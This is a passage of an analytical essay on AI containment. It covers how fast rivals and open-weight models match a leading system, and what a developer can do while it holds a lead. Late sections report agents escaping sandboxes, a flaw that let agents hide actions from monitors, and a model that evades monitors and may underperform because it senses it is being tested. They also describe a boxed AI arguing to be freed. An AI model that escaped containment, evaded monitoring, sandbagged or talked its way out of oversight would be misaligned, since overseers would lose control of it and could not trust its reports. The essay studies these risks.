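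AISI gave less weight to the network attacks because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether a model had stopped because it lacked hacking skill or struggled to keep a long plan going. Nobody defended the simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Several later figures measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch's scoring method to hacking tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's estimate of how long a task open-weight models can complete. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual reasoning test using photographs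 of half-built furniture. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dated each open-weight release against the first closed model to reach the same score on a general index.

| Measurement | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
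| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of task completed | Best open-weight models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Best open-weight models, 2026 | About 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its release in November 2026 | 64 days |
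| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo, on its release in December 2026 | 175 days |

The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how much the measured lag depends on the date of measurement. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model is released and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so a headline written on release day will make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they usually are. Raschka's method also allows the closed model to be slightly better than the open model whose lag he measures against it.

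### Why the real gap may be longer

Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers have not seen, and suggests that those developers may focus more on public ones. A model can then match an older rival's score on public tests without matching its ability on unfamiliar work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set cannot fairly compare models across eras.

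Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models private. Published lags are measured from a model's release, but a boxed system might have existed for months before its release, or might never be released.

A lag can be calculated only after the follower has caught up, so estimates leave out the biggest advances until another model matches them. AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability it had seen in two closed models in April 2026. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due for release by the 27th. The results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) suggest that the jumps were still out of reach for open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi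 K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Those models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

The closed models have since moved further ahead. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record. Epoch's four-month average covers a period that ended in May, so it may no longer hold.

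Someone who has the weights may still lack the hardware to run them. Tom's Hardware noted that Mozilla had compared models running on rented services. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for it uses at least 64 accelerators. Anyone limited to a single server would have to choose a weaker model and would be more than four months behind.

However, a model can be dangerous without matching the best one. Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM-5.3, which Barry placed six to seven months behind the frontier, attacked six recent versions of Firefox. The model studied security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help.

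### Which route the followers took

Each lag in the table is the time between two dates, whether the follower stole the method, trained on the outputs of the leader's model, hired its engineers or worked everything out alone. The figures therefore combine all these routes and don't show how long independent rediscovery takes.

A model's strengths and weaknesses can hint at whether it was distilled from another model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of distilling one of Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggested that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general tests and weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a training set collected from Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. But a company that did its own research, with little of it on hacking,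 would produce a model with the same strengths and weaknesses.

Recent restrictions might have provided a better test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips and American laboratories improved their defences against distillation. If the lag does grow, Chinese developers were probably relying on rented chips, distillation or both. It will be hard to tell which, because both became harder to use at about the same time.

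The best evidence of independent work comes from models released almost together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both came out in September 2026, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed them joint first on Epoch's index. By that measure, OpenAI's lead over its closest competitor lasted only 19 days. Training a large model takes months, so Anthropic could hardly have built Opus 5.5 from Astra's answers. However, the two companies read the same papers and hire from the same small group of people, and a similar overall score does not prove that their models can do all the same things.

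A well-funded competitor already working on the same problem matters more to a developer with a boxed AI than open-weight models do, at least at first. All the measured lags come from models that their developers sold or gave to the public. If a developer boxed its system and kept it secret, others would have no answers to train on and no proof that the system was possible, so open-weight developers might take longer than usual to catch up. Secrecy would slow the competitor much less, and it might box an equivalent system before either company knew about the other's.

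## How each success makes the next system cheaper to build

A competitor with a budget like the leader's may catch up within weeks. Developers with less money must wait until they can afford to train an equivalent system. The cost of matching a given system falls every year, partly for unrelated reasons and partly because the system's success helps later developers.

### The rebuild-cost formula

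Let C₀ be the cost of training a system when it first appears, and let g be the factor by which the cost of matching it falls each year. After t years the rebuild cost is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

and it falls to a budget B after

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln g years.

If a training run costs $1 billion and a newcomer has $10 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold before the newcomer can afford it. This takes 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.7 years if g is 16. At g = 3, a newcomer with a tenth as much money, $1 million, waits 6.3 years, which is only 50% longer.

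*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples of such a fall. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a g of about 3.8. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a g of about 3.2.

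The formula covers only the compute for the final training run. A newcomer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and those costs may fall more slowly.

### Three estimates of how fast methods improve

Most of the fall comes from better methods and data, which let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

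A second team, which also included researchers from Epoch AI, found a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their results on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's capability is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of using more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they used three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in recipes was therefore worth as much as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

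This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest of the three estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each level of capability, it finds the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach that level, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60. The post's guess for the following year, which also took other research into account, was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

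Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

| Estimate | g | Time for $1 billion to become $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 years |
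| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 years |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates partly measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly others can repeat what someone has already done. The other two teams estimated how much improved methods help everyone, including the leader. Catching up can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's answers. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that research may reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than it adds new ones, but its model does not separate the two effects.

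Distillation can account for a large part of the gap. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a more than thirtyfold saving in compute if only the student's training is counted, but someone had to train the teacher first. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, while MIRI included them because followers do train on other models' outputs.

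MIRI asks the relevant question for a boxed system, but its answer may be too high. If followers can't query the system or learn that it exists, the cost of matching it may fall at a pace closer to the slower rates.

Some of the apparent saving also comes from shifting costs from training the model to running it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by an author at MIRI, compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. But it costs more to run because it reasons at length before it answers. That extra cost will matter to someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a dangerous model, but hardly to someone who needs only a few answers from it.

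The tests are another source of error. Developers may train their models to do well on popular tests, which would make later models seem more efficient than they are. The passing score also matters. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy passing score makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could reach it with a little more compute. A hard one makes better methods look like the cause of almost all progress.

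A few unusual models can also determine the result of MIRI's method. The minimum compute needed to reach one capability level fell about twofold a year, while for another level it fell about 30,000-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the second level, and it used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, and nobody thinks methods improved that much in a week. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable for this reason. The author and the critic then each forecast how little compute would be needed to match one DeepSeek model a year after its release. The author expected a twentieth of the original amount and the critic about a thirteenth, though the critic thought even this test would exaggerate the progress.

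### The danger of extrapolating

Using any of these numbers in the formula assumes that g will stay the same for years. They are all for models weaker than the systems people want to box, and the uncertainty is already large. With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for g, the cost of the $1 billion run could take from 6.6 years (at 2) down to 1.2 years (at 50) to fall to $10 million.

Some of the past savings may be hard to repeat, which is one reason to expect a change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design since 2019 with improvements in training text. On what they call a naive reading of their result, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. GPT-2 learned mainly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers could use text from the whole internet and train a separate program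 to pick out the passages most likely to improve a model. Developers can keep refining their data, but they can replace poor data with good data only once.

The falling cost of running a model of a given quality also supports the lower end of the range, near 3, for improvements in method on a fixed task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, this saving is close to the estimates for pretraining.

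### Whether small developers get the same savings

The formula treats an improvement in method as equally valuable to everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models without modern techniques and measuring how much more compute the models needed. Most techniques saved less than half of the compute individually, and all of them together saved less than nine tenths.

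Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, grew with the size of the training run. At the computing budgets of 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. They estimated that, by 2023, all the improvements since 2012 had made large training runs about 3,360 times more efficient, an average gain of 2.1 times a year. At that rate, the cost of the $1 billion run would fall to $10 million in 6.2 years. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the improvement came from two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule of training smaller models on more text. For very small training runs, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

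Developers with large budgets have therefore gained more from better methods than developers with small ones. The result also casts doubt on using past rates of improvement to predict future ones. Successive transformers with one further refinement appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but only because they are getting bigger. Compared with a plain transformer of the same size, they are always twice as efficient. Leading models no longer use LSTMs, so a follower trying to match a 2026 system cannot repeat the saving that came from replacing them.

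These experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out most improvements in data and everything that happens after pretraining.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that small ones had become much more efficient. The least compute a major developer had used to reach a fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. When smaller developers were included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Unlike the experiments, this figure includes gains from better data and from learning from stronger models, which may be why it is so much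 larger.

### Cheaper chips and borrowed models

Hardware also gets cheaper whether or not anybody builds a dangerous AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, hardware gains alone would take more than 11 years to cut the cost of a $1 billion run to $10 million. Savings from hardware and methods multiply, so if methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.5-fold, g is 4.5 and the wait falls from 4.2 years with better methods alone to 3.1 years.

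A newcomer can save far more by downloading the weights of a strong open-weight model and paying only for additional training. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, publishes software and recipes for running MiniMax's open-weight model M2.7 and training it further, including by reinforcement learning. These tools replace some of the know-how a newcomer would otherwise have to hire.

Suppose that nine tenths of the $1 billion went on general training that an open-weight model has already had. The rebuild cost is then $100 million, which saves 2.1 of the 4.2 years at g = 3. Further training can also make a large difference. Epoch AI's review cites research in which single techniques applied after pretraining typically had the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute. But this shortcut only works if someone has released a good enough model to start from. A developer that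 boxes its own system can avoid releasing such a model, but it can't stop others from releasing one.

### Money drawn by success

A successful system also persuades investors to fund its competitors. This does not reduce the rebuild cost, but it increases the budget B that a newcomer can spend. If that budget grows by a factor of h each year, the wait becomes

t = ln(C₀ / B) / (ln g + ln h).

A newcomer that starts with $10 million and doubles its budget every year waits 2.6 years at g = 3 instead of 4.2, because doubling the budget annually has the same effect as doubling g.

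Pilz and colleagues report that investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase among the largest spenders. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. Investors therefore fund both followers' efforts to catch up with last year's systems and the leader's work on a more capable one.

A developer that keeps a boxed system secret gives investors no new reason to fund its rivals. But it has to pay for its own research, and it may struggle to raise billions of dollars without telling investors what it has built.

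### AI that helps to build AI

Developers now use their models to write the code for later ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Outsiders cannot check the company's figures.

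Followers make similar claims. When MiniMax announced M2.7 on 18 March 2026, it said the model did 30% to 50% of the work in certain research and development tasks, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that the model reads research papers, tracks experiments, finds bugs and analyses results for the reinforcement learning team, while people step in for critical decisions. MiniMax had an earlier internal version build the software that organises this work. The percentages are again self-reported, but M2.7 is an open-weight model, so other developers can try using it in the same way.

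Independent evidence also shows that AI coding is spreading well beyond the leading laboratories, though unevenly. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Science* of Python code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The researchers found that AI had written about 29% of the functions (small units of code) from US programmers, and a smaller share in other countries.

None of these figures measures how much cheaper the next AI becomes. Writing code faster saves on salaries and can raise g if researchers find better methods sooner, but it does not reduce the computation in a training run. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding only doubles the speed of the research, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. Even a modest rise in g would matter, though. If AI assistance raised it from 3 to 4, the newcomer with $10 million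 would wait 3.3 years instead of 4.2.

The developer can have its boxed AI write code for the next system, provided that people check the code before using it. Rivals can't use that AI, so they must rely on assistants they can buy, download or build. Using the boxed AI this way could lengthen the developer's lead, but it would also give an untrusted AI a way to influence its successor.

### What the leader and the followers each gain

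Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of these savings. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the leading developer's models improve too.

The next table shows both effects for three developers with fixed budgets, assuming g = 3. Each entry is what the developer's best model would have cost to train in the first year.

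| Time | Leader, spending $1 billion | Company, spending $10 million | Individual, spending $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $10 million | $100,000 |
| After 4.2 years | $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| After 8.4 years | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

If models become dangerous at the capability level that first cost $1 billion to reach, the access effect means that the leader gets there at once, the company after 4.2 years and the individual after 8.4. The leader will have a more capable model by then, but that does not help. Pilz and colleagues give an example from biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For dangers of this kind, more boxes have to hold as the price falls, eventually including boxes run by people whom nobody is watching.

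The performance effect matters more if a model is dangerous only when it is stronger than those defending against it. In every row of the table, the leader's model represents a hundred times as much effective computation as the company's. With the value of k that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, that difference is worth about 0.77 points on their capability scale, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. With that advantage, the leader might find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The company's model in the second row would have been the strongest in the world 4.2 years earlier, but it may now be easy to defend against. In that case, the leader's latest model is the most dangerous one, and the leader needs a good box for every new generation.

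The leader's advantage can shrink if its models approach a ceiling, beyond which better performance has little practical use. Programs that read handwritten digits were more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so later developers could match them but had almost no room to surpass them. At a ceiling, the leader's remaining advantage is that it can afford to run more copies. Running more copies might be enough to defend a computer network, but it would not help against a weapon that has no defence.

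### Whether scarce compute keeps followers out

The main objection to this reasoning is that leading systems still need more compute than almost anyone can obtain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and their compute has grown about fivefold a year. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for one chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Few organisations can get that many chips in one place, even if they have the money.

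Mertens and colleagues support this objection for the best models. They attributed 80% to 90% of those models' performance to compute. Between the first and last parts of the period they studied, the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements in method shared by all developers contributed only a factor of 7.5. They concluded that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals.

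But a follower who only wants to match a fixed capability needs less compute each year, however much the leader spends. The eight-chip server from the earlier example would take about a thousand years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to match the resulting model falls threefold a year, then after 6.3 years of progress the same server could train a match in one year. That point would come after 3.9 years at a sixfold rate and 2.5 years at a 16-fold rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, if progress continues unabated, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

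Any method may need some minimum amount of computation to produce a given capability, which the formula does not include. The number of operations needed would stop falling at that minimum, but the cost in dollars would keep falling as long as chips kept getting cheaper. Scarcity could therefore delay a fixed capability for a long time, but it could prevent that capability permanently only if hardware progress also stopped.

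The delay might also get longer. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029, as investors reached their limits or chip factories ran out of capacity. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest efficiency gains appear only in ever larger training runs, improvements in method would slow too. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting shortage of compute could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A developer with a small budget would need those methods.

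## What a developer can do with the time that containment buys

If a developer boxes its system well and no copy leaks, the box gives the developer time, which is all that Yampolskiy and Thiergart expected a box to do. That time runs out when somebody else builds an equivalent system and runs it without adequate containment. The value of the box therefore depends on what the developer can finish before then.

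A developer won't know how long its lead will last. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September 2026 lasted 19 days, while an open-weight model took more than eight months to pass GPT-5. Suppose a developer expects its lead to average six months, and a rival that hasn't caught up yet is equally likely to do so in any given week. The chance that the lead lasts at least t months is then e^(−t/6). A one-month project has an 85% chance of finishing in time, a three-month project 61%, and a six-month project 37%. Work that is useful even when half finished is therefore a better bet than a plan that works only if completed.

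### Research on the contained system

Babcock and colleagues wanted containment mainly so that developers could test their AIs. With a working box, a developer can run experiments that would be reckless outside it. For example, the developer can leave a loophole in a simulated company network, record whether the AI uses it, change the training, and try again with a loophole the AI has not seen. Other developers who train their systems in similar ways probably have similar problems, so publishing the results could help them too. If the developer keeps the results secret, they protect people only from its own AI, which is already contained.

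OpenAI did some work of this kind in the autumn of 2026. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

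Eleven days were enough for useful repairs, but outsiders had found other weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, described a pilot review they had done earlier in the year of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that one vulnerability they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

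Testing whether a box holds is easier than testing what the AI would do outside it. An agent that reaches the internet has plainly escaped, but an AI may behave well in a test only because it noticed that it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi suspects that it did poorly on some biology tests because it sensed that it was being evaluated, though the results might have a more ordinary explanation. But if tests become less informative as models become more capable, a developer will learn less from extra months of testing when it needs them most.

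A developer might get more safety research done by having the boxed AI do it. But OpenAI's list of threats includes a model that alters evaluation results or misleads researchers about experiments. Such sabotage could look like ordinary work and affect the safety of later models. The boxed AI would be most useful for questions whose answers people can easily check, such as whether a change in training makes a model cheat less often on a new set of tasks. The developer has a greater need to know whether a much stronger successor would also be safe, but the AI's answer to that question would be harder to check.

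### Strengthening defences before the capability spreads

A developer can also use the interval to prepare the rest of the world. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls the interval an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. If experts foresee the capability three months before the first model has it, and others take six months to catch up, the buffer lasts nine months.

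Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI away from malicious people indefinitely. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thought this would fail because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. She compared this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restrictions on developing and spreading AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments and companies to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

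Toner proposed that developers lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a capability and by forecasting it earlier, for example by running trials to measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. A box helps delay access, mainly by slowing followers who would otherwise train on the model's answers. When followers don't need those answers, the main benefit of a box is that attackers can't use the developer's own model in the meantime.

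Only some defences can be put in place within a few months. Toner's examples for computer security include training the people who run power grids and other essential services, and building new defensive tools with the best models available. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. A company can often fix a software flaw within days, and a government can buy masks within months, but decades of research have not yet produced a universal flu vaccine. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking. That is long enough for the quick defences, but work on the slow ones would have to start years before anyone has the dangerous model.

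Toner admitted that even a well-used buffer might be too short. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case there might be no buffer, since the weights would already be on people's computers.

She also limited her argument to people misusing AI. She was much less confident that the strategy would work against an AI that acts on its own, because societies have a lot of experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than they are. Bernardi and colleagues were more willing to extend the idea, and included the loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples. Some defences help in both cases, since neither a criminal nor an escaped AI can use a flaw that has been repaired. But those repairs would do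 less to hinder an AI that could find flaws its defenders' tools had missed, which is the kind of AI that boxes are meant to contain.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest attempt so far to use such a buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

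The company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. This was looser than boxing, because dozens of organisations could use the model on their own systems. Some had been using it for several weeks before the announcement, so defenders had a slightly longer head start than the public dates suggest. Willison (2026), an outside developer, supported the decision to restrict access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

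One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had fixed both by the time Anthropic described them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

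These are Anthropic's own figures, and they count flaws found, not flaws fixed. Somebody still has to write each repair, and users have to install it. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox succeeded after repairs were written but before users had installed them. Finding thousands of flaws quickly can therefore create a backlog that outlasts the lead.

Tests by the AI Security Institute give an idea of how long Anthropic's lead lasted. In April, Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done the same. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally good, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a second company now had a model that could complete the attack, and Anthropic had no say in who used it. By July, Moonshot's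 Kimi K3 had also completed the attack once.

On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. According to mythos.one, a personal website, Anthropic offers the model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only approved users can use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model.

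Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted people to use models of this class widely, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, so the release did not break a promise. The public record doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 made it move sooner. The public waited nine weeks for the model, but the restrictions on hacking lasted longer. In October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic was still deciding who could use the model's full hacking abilities, and security professionals had to apply through a three-tier programme for access with fewer blocks.

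### Using a sole oracle to stop the others

Repairing software helps the world cope with the next system. A more ambitious developer might try to prevent anyone from building the next system, or at least an unsafe one. The forum commenter had this in mind when asking whether a group that had the only oracle for six months could save the world. The group would ask its oracle how to stop rival projects, then act on the answer before the first rival finished.

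In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls such a step a pivotal act, meaning a large task, done with an AI's help, that prevents other people from building an AI that would destroy the world. He used the example of destroying all the GPUs, the chips most developers use for training, to illustrate how powerful the act would have to be, and did not offer it as a plan. To do more than lengthen the developer's lead, the act would have to reach secret projects as well as known ones and keep working as chips and training methods improved.

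The plan depends on whether people can trust the oracle's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares's gatekeeper Alice had to carry out steps she did not fully understand, and a plan to disable the world's AI projects would have many such steps. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. Software with a checkable proof of its security, for example, would be very useful against hackers but would not stop another company from training an AI. If Yudkowsky is right, a box can't make a pivotal act safe, because the developer would need an AI that was trustworthy without the box. He has not proved this, and someone may yet think of an exception.

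Even with good advice, the plan would give one group enormous power. A developer that can shut down any AI project in the world could also threaten governments and companies that have nothing to do with AI. Nobody would have elected it, and outsiders would have to rely on its promise to use the power only once. The people in charge might be sincere, but they could change their minds or lose control of the company to someone else.

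Rivals would also react before the plan was complete. A government that learned a foreign laboratory was preparing to disable its computers could speed up its own project, steal the oracle's weights or attack the laboratory's data centre. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a laboratory with such aims would find it harder to cooperate with others and make the race more dangerous. Secrecy might delay such reactions, but rivals could still suspect the plan, especially since writers have discussed the strategy openly for years.

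A supporter could reply that even a badly governed monopoly, with all these dangers, might be better than letting a careless developer go ahead, if an uncontained superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But to make that comparison, a developer has to know that its oracle's plan will work, and finding out takes time from the same six months. With the invented figures above, a group that spent three months making its oracle trustworthy and then needed three more for the act would have a 37% chance of finishing before the first rival. A failed attempt could also be worse than none, because it would show every rival that the system exists and what its owner meant to do with it.

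### Whether to free the AI before a worse one comes

People who play the AI box game have come up with another argument for acting early, one that involves no bribes or threats. The AI tells its keepers that sooner or later somebody will build an AI without boxing it, that this unboxed AI will take over the world, and that the only way to prevent this is to free the boxed AI first. It argues that it is more likely to be safe than the unboxed AI because its own builders were careful enough to box it.

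The argument accepts that others can build the system and then uses this fact against the box. To see what it would take for the conclusion to follow, let p be the chance that this AI is safe if the keepers free it. Let u be the chance that, if they don't, somebody else will free a worse one, and s the chance that the world survives that. Assume for now that the first AI, once free, would stop the second. Then the chance of survival is

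p if they free it, and 1 − u(1 − s) if they keep it in the box.

Suppose the rival AI has a 10% chance of being safe (s) and the boxed AI has a 30% chance (p). If the chance that somebody frees the rival (u) is 90%, keeping the AI boxed gives a 19% chance of survival, so freeing it would be right. But if u is 50%, keeping it boxed gives a 55% chance, and freeing it would reduce that to 30%, even though it is three times as likely to be safe as its rival. The claim that careful people built the boxed AI supports only the conclusion that p is greater than s, which is enough to justify release only if somebody is certain to free the rival.

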